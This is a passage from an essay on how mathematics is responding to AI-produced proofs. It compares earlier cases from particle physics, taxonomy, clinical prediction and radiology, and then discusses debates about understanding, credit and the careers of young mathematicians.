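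De Millo and colleagues' 1979 point about informal requirements still holds. Gonthier worked hard to make his statement easy to check, but some of the Lean code in OpenAI's October release did not state the main result of the paper it came with. AI makes this problem more common because it produces so many statements for people to read.

Stewart's complaint about explanation has also lasted, and William Thurston later defended human understanding as the purpose of mathematics. After fifty years, nobody has found the short proof that Halmos expected, though he allowed a century for it. Formalizing a proof used to help people understand it a little better, because people like Gonthier had to find simplifications to finish the work. An AI that can write 17 million lines of Lean has much less need to simplify, and the people who receive its proof have not done the work that taught Gonthier so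 much.

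## How did other sciences respond when machines took over expert work?

The mathematicians Appel, Haken and Hales chose to use computers for calculations that nobody wanted to do by hand. Particle physicists in the 1960s employed people, mostly women, to do similar work, and had to decide how much of it to give to machines.

### Bubble-chamber photographs

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling. When physicists release the pressure, a charged particle crossing the tank leaves a trail of tiny bubbles. Cameras photograph the trail from several angles, and physicists work out the particle's momentum from how much a magnetic field bends its path. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, says one of its chambers produced more than 40 million photographs in 12 years.

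People called scanners searched the photographs for the kinds of event physicists had asked for. They worked in the dark, and their shifts lasted four hours because the job strained their eyes. Women worked the shifts between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and men, often students, worked through the night. At first they noted positions with a pencil. Later they used measuring equipment linked to a computer, and a program sent back a message if it needed more measurements. Madeleine Znoy, a scanner, once got through 750 images in a shift. She hadn't missed anything, though the physicists assumed she had. Even at that speed, one person would have needed tens of thousands of shifts to see all the photographs.

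Physicists disagreed about how to get through so many pictures. In *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (1992), the historian Peter Galison writes that each solution was also "an argument about the boundary of what it meant to be a physicist". His history of the field's instruments, *Image and Logic* (1997), contrasts Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley with physicists at CERN such as Lew Kowarski.

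Alvarez wanted machines that helped people. An operator would find the event and guide the machine to it, and the machine would measure the tracks. He thought people were remarkably good at recognising patterns and might notice something that nobody had told them to look for. In 1956 his group discovered a form of nuclear fusion because people noticed odd muon tracks in photographs taken for another purpose. Kowarski expected machines to take over from people one function at a time.

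The best-known automatic device swept a spot of light across the film and recorded where the light met a track. Paul Hough and Brian Powell began developing it in 1959, but CERN did not finish measuring the first bubble-chamber experiment on it until July 1965, Powell reports. People still had to choose the photographs. Meanwhile, physicists using Alvarez's approach were discovering one new particle after another, and Alvarez won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1968.

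Computers had replaced many of the scanning teams by the late 1970s, according to *Old data, new insights* (2025), an article from STFC, the British research council that funds particle physics. But physicists were also abandoning film for newer detectors, which recorded particles electronically in a form that computers could read directly. Andy Chisholm of the University of Birmingham, who is now digitising old bubble-chamber film, still has to mark the tracks by hand, though he hopes to use AI. His project is small and mostly his own work, so it doesn't prove that a computer couldn't do the marking, but it suggests that scanners lost their jobs largely because physicists stopped taking photographs, and only partly because computers could read them.

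Dozens of women worked as scanners at CERN and elsewhere until the mid-1980s, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Projection and measuring machines at CERN*. One of them, Znoy, moved to a newer experiment and then to a team coordinating electronics for another experiment. Her career is poor evidence of what happened to the others, because she told her story in a book for the laboratory's fiftieth anniversary. Such a book was unlikely to feature someone who had lost her job.

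Scanners had trouble getting credit long before machines replaced them. In *Human Computers as Instruments*, Creţu studies the women who scanned particle tracks in photographic plates at Bristol from the late 1930s. One plate of four square centimetres could hold about 1,700 tracks and take 60 hours to scan. The laboratory hired women without training in physics, and Creţu argues that scientists treated them as instruments and did not fully recognise them as producers of knowledge. Antonia Maury, who classified stars at Harvard in the 1890s, also had to fight for credit. She told the observatory's director that she should have "full credit for my theory" before he passed her work to somebody else. Journals now tell scientists to treat AI models as tools, which is much more justified than treating these women that way.

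### Classifying by computer and by DNA

Unlike the physicists, who agreed on what a correctly measured track was, taxonomists (the biologists who classify living things) had no agreed standard for a correct classification when computers arrived.

A taxonomist might spend decades on one family of beetles, learning which features show how the species are related. In the late 1950s Peter Sneath, a microbiologist in London, and Robert Sokal, an entomologist at the University of Kansas, independently tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Sneath worked on bacteria, calculating first by hand and then on a computer. Sokal worked on bees with his colleague Charles Michener. Sokal and Sneath set out their approach, numerical taxonomy, in a 1963 book.

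The method begins with a list of features, often a hundred or more, which all count equally. One simple measure of how similar two organisms are is

similarity = number of features on which they agree / number of features compared.

Suppose bees A and B agree on 80 of 100 features, A and C on 60, and B and C on 50. The computer first groups A with B. It then averages their similarities to C, which gives 55 of 100, and continues until it has arranged all the bees in a tree.

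Ernst Mayr and other leading taxonomists objected that features are not equally informative. A whale looks like a fish because both swim, but its anatomy shows that it descends from land mammals. Someone who knows the animals can discount the fins. Sokal and Sneath answered that nobody could reproduce an expert's intuition, and that misleading similarities should matter little if taxonomists compared enough features.

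The numerical taxonomists' strongest claim was that two people who followed the same procedure would reach the same classification. This was true only if they first chose the same features, measure of similarity and way of forming groups. Different choices could produce different trees from the same specimens. The computer made the calculation repeatable, but a person still had to make those choices. No experiment could settle which tree was right, because Mayr wanted a classification to reflect evolution, while the numerical taxonomists wanted it to summarise overall similarity.

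Neither side won. A third group, the cladists, followed the German entomologist Willi Hennig in grouping species strictly by common ancestry, using features that had newly evolved in a shared ancestor. Most taxonomists eventually adopted this principle, so Mayr's side was right to doubt overall similarity. But they also adopted computers, which now build evolutionary trees from DNA, so any hope Mayr's side had of keeping computers out of classification failed. Bacteriologists had been more willing to use Sneath's original methods, probably because bacteria have few visible features for an expert to judge.

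A second fight began in 2003, when Paul Hebert and his colleagues at the University of Guelph proposed DNA barcoding. A technician reads about 650 DNA letters of a gene that most animals have, and a computer looks for the closest match in a library of known species. In an early test, Hebert's team built the library from one moth or butterfly from each of 200 species, and the method identified every further specimen correctly.

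Many taxonomists feared that barcoding would take money from their own work and reduce them to suppliers of names. They also pointed out that species that separated recently may have the same barcode, and that interbreeding can carry one species' version of the barcode gene into another. In 2004 Hebert and his colleagues used barcodes, along with caterpillars' appearance and food plants, to argue that a single Costa Rican butterfly was really ten species. Andrew Brower reanalysed the DNA two years later and found support for three to seven.

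The most useful evidence came from Christopher Meyer and Gustav Paulay's 2005 test of DNA barcoding on cowries, a family of sea snails that specialists had already studied thoroughly. When the reference library was nearly complete, barcoding misidentified less than 4% of specimens. When they instead used a fixed amount of genetic difference to decide what counted as a new species, the error rate was at least 17%. Barcoding was therefore good at recognising species that taxonomists had already classified and much worse at finding new ones.

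Practice has largely followed that result. Inspectors use barcodes to catch mislabelled fish, and ecologists use them to identify thousands of insects, but most taxonomists still describe a new species from its anatomy as well as its DNA. The argument continues. In 2021 Michael Sharkey and his colleagues named 403 new species of wasp mostly from their barcodes and a photograph of each, and other taxonomists complained that the descriptions were too thin.

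### Formulas against clinicians

Clinical psychologists had much clearer evidence than the taxonomists, but it changed their practice less. Their work often involves predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The alternative to their judgment hardly required a machine, since an early version involved only counting.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole. He predicted how each man would do by counting how many of 21 facts about him, such as his age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,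 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, knew of no earlier comparison of the two methods.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula did at least as well as the clinician in every study, after correcting a statistical error in one of them. In a study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a scale of 30 factors predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of patients, while psychiatrists did so for about 45%. Many of the factors were psychiatrists' impressions. The formula took over only the last step, combining the facts into a prediction.

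People seem to be bad at that step partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. Every formula was more accurate than the clinician it copied, because it always weighted the evidence in the same way.

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. They treated a difference as meaningful if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

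| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 |

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians, even though the clinicians usually had more information. The clinicians' experience made little difference to their accuracy.

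This is strong evidence, but in nearly half of the studies the formula's only real advantage was its lower price. The studies also cover only predictions that someone could later mark right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about other decisions, such as whether a therapist should bring up a patient's family.

Clinicians objected that they can notice rare facts that no formula includes, a good point that Meehl himself had raised. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anybody who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict the opposite. In practice, though, clinicians seem to make too many exceptions. If their exceptions were usually justified, they would have outpredicted the formulas in more of the comparisons.

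A more popular objection was that good clinicians use both methods. Grove and Meehl replied that this is impossible when the two disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

Clinicians mostly kept relying on their own judgement. For *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), Vrieze and Grove sent a questionnaire to 491 American clinical psychologists. Of the 183 who replied, 98% combined information by judgement and 31% used a formula. The most common reason given for not using formulas was that the idea seemed conceptually misguided. Hiring is similar. In *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (2022), Neumann, Niessen and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which 2.5% of industrial psychologists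 relied on formulas. In their own surveys, they found that many people who make hiring decisions still mostly used judgement.

Grove and Meehl mainly blame poor scientific education, followed by fear of unemployment, wounded pride and a general dislike of computers that outdo people. They call it a clear case of resistance to discovery in Barber's sense. They were not neutral, since Meehl had argued for formulas for more than 40 years, but the 2009 survey partly supports their point about education. Differences in how much psychologists' graduate programs had covered formulas accounted for most of the other patterns in who used them.

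Respondents to Neumann and colleagues' surveys gave more practical reasons. They often had no formula available, did not record their impressions as numbers, and expected clients or managers to object. Neumann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people worried about losing professional status if they used standardised methods. A psychologist who makes a bad decision by following a formula may well look lazier than one who uses judgement and is wrong more often.

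Banks adopted formulas far more readily than clinicians did. They have used credit scores to decide on loans for decades. A bank can order its loan officers to follow the score, while most clinicians decide for themselves how to reach a prediction.

### Radiologists after Hinton's warning

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still short of radiologists. American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

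He was right that the software would improve quickly. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. But most check for only one or a few conditions in one kind of image, and a radiologist has to deal with whatever the scan shows. Reading images is also only part of the job. Researchers who followed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver found that reading took about 36% of the radiologists' time. The rest went on tasks such as supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. Doctors also order more scans as scanning becomes faster and cheaper, so a tool that saves time on each image doesn't necessarily reduce the number of radiologists needed.

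Hinton's advice could have done harm if students had followed it. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that worry about AI had put them off. The young mathematicians who told Brandenberger and colleagues that they were less likely to stay in the field may be making a similar mistake, or they may be right to consider leaving. Radiology is not a close enough comparison to settle which, because proving theorems is a larger part of a mathematician's job than any single narrow task is of a radiologist's.

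Radiologists had already had one disappointing experience with computers. In 1998 American regulators approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and the public health insurer Medicare soon began paying extra for its use. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and his colleagues compared clinics before and after they installed it. Biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear improvement in finding cancer. A much larger study in 2015 also found no benefit, but by then most American clinics were using the software. Unlike the psychologists, radiologists had widely adopted a tool that didn't help, probably in large part because of the extra payment.

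The evidence for today's software is much better. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without it, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, the software scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

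Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it cut the number of readings by 44%. Extra cancers found at screening might be slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble, so it also matters how many cancers appeared between screenings. There were 12% fewer of these with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that it reduces the number of dangerous cancers missed.

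A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether AI could work alone. But a 44% cut would remove a lot of work if the number of women screened stayed the same. Hinton's prediction may come true for mammography well before it does for radiology as a whole, because the task is narrow and the images are all alike.

### One funeral at a time

People often explain resistance to new methods with a remark by the physicist Max Planck, usually shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time". He thought a new truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

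The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, half of them at 61 or younger. They used software to find closely related papers, and so divided the scientists' work into 3,076 small subfields. They then matched these with about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

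They then compared how publication changed in the two groups after the death. Suppose outsiders' papers fell from 100 to 90 a year in the subfields that lost a star, and from 100 to 83 in the others. Outsiders in the subfields that lost a star would then have published about 8% more than expected, because 90 is about 8% more than 83, even though their output fell.

The real effects were similar. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different literature. Their contribution to the most cited 1% of papers rose by about 38%. Total output in the subfields hardly changed. The newcomers wrote less on their previous topics, so they did not publish more overall.

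Few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders directly, although Planck's remark suggests stubborn old men doing so. Fewer than 1% sat on the panels that award grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators had influence over funding or journals, but these differences were often too uncertain to rely on.

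The study concerns people with new ideas, and machines did not compete with scientists in any of these subfields. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Earlier researchers had tested Planck's claim about older scientists more directly and found little support for it. One of them was David Hull, a philosopher who also wrote a history of the taxonomists' quarrels.

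Generational turnover explains little about how scientists respond to machines. Fifty-five years after Meehl's book, most of the psychologists who first read it had retired or died, but their successors still preferred judgement to formulas, as their teachers had taught them to. Scientists have also accepted machines without a change of generation, as researchers who predict protein structures did with AlphaFold.

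### Who decided?

The power to decide whether to use a machine explains more than age does.

| Case | Whose work did the machine do? | Who decided whether to use it? | What happened to the workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble chambers | Scanners | Physicists | Their jobs disappeared along with film |
| Numerical taxonomy | Taxonomists | Taxonomists | They kept their jobs and later adopted other programs |
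| DNA barcoding | Taxonomists | Anyone who could pay for sequencing | They still describe new species and name the specimens in the library |
| Clinical prediction | Clinicians | Mostly clinicians | They changed little |
| Radiology | Radiologists | Hospitals and screening programmes, with radiologists | Their numbers grew |

The scanners were the only group whose occupation disappeared, and they had the least say in the change. Andrew Abbott argues that professions defend their territory against each other, but the scanners had no profession to defend their work. Mathematicians have more say than the scanners had, but less than some other groups. They control their journals and university posts, so nobody can make them use AI, but they couldn't stop OpenAI from solving their problems.

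In each case the machine took over only part of the work, at least at first. People still had to choose what to look for, decide which features counted or deal with unusual cases. Critics were often right about these tasks but underestimated how well the machine could do the others. Enthusiasts tended to expect too much of the machine, as Hinton did when he treated reading images as the whole of radiology.

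The cases differ most in whether the two sides could agree on a right answer. Doctors could be persuaded by a trial because it could show whether women developed cancer before their next screening. Taxonomists disagreed about whether classification should follow ancestry or similarity, which no trial could settle. Agreement on the test was not always enough, though. Psychologists could check who had broken parole, but they still ignored the formula.

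These cases are not a random sample, so the share in which experts kept their jobs does not predict what will happen in future cases. People remember them because somebody fought the change or because a famous scientist made a bad prediction. Trained people once counted blood cells and read DNA sequences by eye, but few historians write about the machines that took over this work, because hardly anyone objected. A researcher might get a fairer sample by listing every task in a 1960 laboratory manual that required a trained person, then finding out who or what does each one now.

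## What is lost if people no longer learn by finding results themselves?

A hospital that buys a machine to count blood cells loses very little, because it only wanted the count. Many mathematicians want more than the answer, because they learn from working on a problem even when they fail to solve it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls hearing of Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11 and trying to prove it, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, hoping to see why none of them was itself a cube, and then took the differences of those differences.

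| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
|---|---|
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He found by experiment that every power ends in a constant like this, and that for nth powers the constant is 1 × 2 × … × n. This didn't help with Fermat's Last Theorem, but when his teachers reached difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. A child who asks an AI model the same question today gets an answer at once and has no reason to draw up the table.

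### The argument from understanding

The Fields medallists' declaration contains a version of an argument that many critics of AI mathematics share. It has three premises:

1. Mathematicians do research so that people will understand mathematics better.
2. Solved problems used to be a good sign of better understanding, because people had to learn so much to solve them.
3. AI can solve a problem without anybody learning much.

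If people no longer learn by finding results themselves, the number of solved problems no longer measures how much they understand. The critics conclude that this number may rise while understanding falls. That doesn't quite follow, because understanding would fall only if people also stopped learning in other ways, such as by studying the machine's proofs.

*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which mathematicians publish results without gaining expertise. Because universities reward people for publishing papers and settling conjectures, an ambitious mathematician's best strategy in that future is "playing the slot machine for conjectures". An AI picks the problems, solves them and checks the work, and the mathematician can post several short papers a day. Litt presented this scenario in a talk at a summit at OpenAI in August 2026, and called it a future to avoid rather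 than a prediction.

Some of this had already begun. Three groups had proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously with very similar proofs, and two of the groups said AI had found their proofs. On MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer each other's questions, the numbers of questions and answers had both fallen since the start of 2025.

### Thurston and the field he emptied

The classic statement of the first premise is "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), by the topologist and Fields medallist William Thurston. He proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics instead of asking what they accomplish. He took the controversy over the four-colour theorem as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof, since few seriously doubted the result.

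Thurston used the derivative to illustrate what he meant by understanding. A person can think of it as the slope of a curve, as the speed of something at one moment, or as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. The differences between these ways of thinking begin to vanish once somebody writes down a formal definition, but a mathematician needs several of them to use derivatives well. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) restates the idea for the current dispute, calling theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product.

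Thurston's essay matters partly because he wrote it three decades before mathematicians had any need to defend their subject against machines that prove theorems. Mathematicians who now say that their subject is about understanding are therefore repeating an older view, even if it can look like a new defence.

Thurston also described how his own success had once damaged a field. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved one striking theorem after another, and within a few years other people began to leave. Mathematicians advised students to stay away because he was "cleaning out" the subject. Thurston thought interesting questions remained. He blamed the way he had written up his results, which only readers who shared his background could follow, and a system of credit that gave newcomers little reason to enter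 a field where someone else was proving all the theorems.

When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead spent much of his time explaining his methods and building tools, and left many theorems for other people to prove. The foliations story is the best support for the medallists' fear about fertile ground, because it happened. It also shows that the damage can happen without AI, and that whoever produces the theorems can do a good deal to prevent it.

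### Would anyone notice?

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, extended the worry to all of science in "Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research" (2024). They warned that scientists who rely on AI might produce more while understanding less, and might not notice.

Messeri and Crockett start from a well-known 2002 psychology study, in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Messeri and Crockett think AI tools will encourage the same overconfidence in scientists, who may believe they understand a subject because a tool makes accurate predictions about it. Scientists may also believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they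 are considering only those the tool can test. And they may treat its output as neutral, although it reflects the data and the people behind it.

Messeri and Crockett reported no experiment, but some young mathematicians have since described something similar. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey said that AI supplied endless suggestions, and that they had missed some obvious observations because AI hadn't suggested them. It was hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when AI had already offered five. Another respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains. You can walk across and see that every plank is solid, but you have never touched the walls of the valley and don't know why the bridge had to be there.

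In the most relevant experiment, Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it, though they didn't think they had learned less. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely removed the harm. School exercises aren't research, but the result supports the idea that people learn from struggling with a problem as well as from seeing its solution. It also suggests that the effect on learning depends a good deal on how people use the tool.

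Acemoglu et al. (2026) use a theoretical model to show how individual losses could add up. In the model, people who work things out for themselves also add to general knowledge that helps everybody else. Good AI advice improves each decision but weakens the incentive to learn. If the advice is accurate enough, and people cut back their own effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. The model uses no data from mathematics, so it shows that the critics' conclusion is possible but not how likely it is.

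### Is understanding the aim?

Gowers disputes the first premise. He thinks mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems as a way to get there. To him, the declaration seems to imply that mathematicians like him have the wrong temperament. He thinks the mix of temperaments has been good for the subject.

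This is a fair objection to the declaration's wording, but if anything it makes the situation look worse. Someone who wants to understand can still learn from a machine's proof, but someone who loves being the one to solve the problem has lost more. Gowers doesn't claim otherwise, and he agrees that mathematics is in a crisis. His research group at Cambridge had been studying how people find proofs so that computers could do the same, and language models have removed one of its main reasons for existing.

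In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) also denies that mathematicians agree on their goals. Some want to solve problems and others think of mathematics as play or poetry. The number theorist Michael Harris suspects that "understanding" is partly a respectable name for play. He reports in *Boston Review* that "understand" appeared in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals that his department sent to the National Science Foundation in one year. This fits his suspicion, since one would expect mathematicians to use the respectable name when they apply for funding.

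Mathematicians have also changed what they reward before. *Math after AI* (2026) notes that in sixteenth-century Italy they won jobs through equation-solving duels, and that for much of history calculation mattered more than rigorous proof. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, concludes that mathematicians should now decide openly what they value, and not be embarrassed when outsiders accuse them of unfairly changing their standards. It is reasonable to value proofs less once they become easy to produce.

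The medallists call students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession and say that mathematicians nurture them with great care. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, doubts that the profession ever did so. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) cites the careers of people whose work underlies the study of fluids and related equations. Olga Ladyzhenskaya settled the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes problem in 1958 and was passed over for the Fields Medal that year. Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, heard when she looked for a job that "people did not hire women". Pachter adds that three years after he arrived at Berkeley, the department lost a large grant because it mentored students poorly.

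These cases show that mathematicians have often failed to live up to their stated aim, and they are a good reason to doubt that the profession will protect its students now without outside pressure. They don't show that the aim is wrong, or that AI companies would serve it better.

### An economy built on theorems

Some people who otherwise sympathise with the medallists criticise the second premise, that solving problems was a good measure of understanding. David Bessis left mathematical research more than 15 years ago and founded a machine-learning company. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he says the profession gives credit for theorems and almost none for the ideas that make them possible.

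He gives his own work as an example. In one paper, which he never submitted to a journal, he invented definitions that made a whole area easier to think about, and the theorems then followed without much difficulty. He used one of the definitions in another paper to settle a well-known conjecture, and that paper made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, a much better mathematician. G. H. Hardy, the most famous English mathematician of his day, called explaining other people's work a job "for second-rate minds".

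Judging mathematicians by the problems they solved worked because anyone who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly had a new idea. Hiring committees could therefore count theorems and usually select people with new ideas. Bessis accepts that solved problems were a useful sign of new ideas, but thinks mathematicians came to confuse the two.

In April 2026, Bessis imagined a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI company proves the Riemann hypothesis within a year with two million lines of Lean. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls discussing the end of the theorem economy with about a hundred students and mathematicians in Paris on 18 November. The real proof came two days later and was more than eight times as long as the one he had imagined.

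M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, published a reply to 25 Fields medallists on Proofs and Prompts. He agrees with Gallagher that the profession rewarded output long before AI. He regrets that the medallists used their prestige to criticise companies, which nobody expected to share their goals, instead of pushing universities to change what they reward.

### Can people learn from a problem that AI has solved?

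Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts the first premise and rejects the third. In his reply on Proofs and Prompts, he argues that people can study a machine's proof as they study a human one. This may take "a village of mathematicians", but so has the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof so long that no individual has fully absorbed it. Mathematicians also use theorems they have never digested every day. He expects machine proofs to make them think harder about what is worth understanding.

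Nguyen is clearly right about some AI results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which fits in a tweet and can be checked by any mathematician. Nguyen is less clearly right about the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines long. The group theorists could at least ask each other what a step was for. But one doctoral student in Brandenberger and colleagues' survey lost several weeks trying to understand an AI-written paper close to the student's own project, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it.

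People also have to want to study the proof. Thurston's theorems on foliations were available to everyone, and mathematicians left the field anyway. Nguyen's argument shows that AI need not reduce understanding, but he says little about who will pay the villagers or give them credit.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) disputes that learning is lost once a problem is solved, because a person can still work on it afterwards. Mathematicians who value working out a result themselves can ignore the existing answer. Gans admits that people don't really behave this way, but students do when they solve exercises with answers at the back of the book, and the Mathathon teams searched for new proofs of old theorems. The difficulty comes later, when a student needs a new result to get a job.

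Gans also argues that people had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations since the nineteenth century, so they should already have learned whatever the search could teach. This is hard to believe, since the method that led to the solution, developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, is only a few years old. He also asks why nobody mourned when Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture. But several teams spent about three years working through Perelman's papers and wrote detailed accounts of the proof, which is the process the medallists want to keep. Perelman's case supports Gans only if mathematicians do the same for the AI proofs.

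### Problems small enough for a student

Learning by solving problems matters most to people who are still training. An adviser usually starts a doctoral student on a question that is new but not too hard, and AI now answers such questions fastest. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey wrote their first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations that an AI could have done easily. The respondent learned a great deal, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent wants advisers to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT can do them.

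Advisers could easily agree to that, but journals might not publish the results. Another respondent said it was no longer possible to publish partial progress on a problem, because somebody might quickly post a full solution. One respondent had an adviser who expected students to use AI heavily, which left less time to learn slowly, while another avoided AI in order to develop as a mathematician and watched students who used it publish more.

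AI also makes it harder for teachers to tell who has learned. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI makes students look fluent whether or not the mathematics is correct, and asks what graduate programmes should now assess. Oral exams are the obvious answer, though they take teachers more time.

Some students have decided to leave the profession. *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) is a letter from an anonymous doctoral student who had fully intended to have an academic career. The student denies leaving because of job security or because AI does better mathematics, and says that the profession is becoming "something I did not sign up for". Others worry about jobs. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 76% of the young mathematicians surveyed expected AI to make it harder for them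 to get a tenure-track post, while 7% expected AI to make it easier.

These expectations may be wrong, as the medical students' fears about radiology were. The first full round of applications since the summer's results is now under way, so most counts of applicants, advertised posts and new grants won't be available until 2027.

There are plausible arguments both for and against expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs for mathematicians. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI computing for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. But Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, give reasons to expect that mathematicians will keep their jobs. Donors have endowed many posts specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally cannot spend that money on anything else. Students still want human teachers, even though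 excellent lectures have been free online for years. Braverman estimates that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so cutting their jobs would save the government little. Most of these reasons apply more strongly to people who already have posts than to people looking for their first.

### Careers and topics in other sciences

There is much more data on careers in the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the researchers had used AI. The model agreed well with human experts and identified about 311,000 papers that used AI,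 or 0.75% of the total.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also counted junior scientists, who had not yet led a project, and established scientists, who had.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |
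| Expected years for a junior scientist to become established | 7.33 | 8.70 |

Junior scientists who used AI therefore did well, but teams that used it had room for fewer of them.

To measure how widely research ranged, Hao and colleagues used a model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful. Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who followed up on AI research engaged with one another 22% less.

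The study compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't prove that AI helps scientists' careers and harms science. Those who chose it may have been more ambitious, worked in better-funded laboratories or belonged to faster-growing fields. As in Kusumegi and colleagues' study, prolific authors also have more chances to count as AI users. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared people with similar early careers, and concluded that AI itself was partly responsible. That comparison helps, but it can't account for every difference between the two groups. Teams that use AI may be smaller because a project on a computer needs fewer people than one in a laboratory.

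The evidence for narrowing has similar problems. AI papers share a vocabulary, which could make them look alike even if their subjects differed. They also made up under 1% of the total, so their clustering can't have narrowed science as a whole by much so far.

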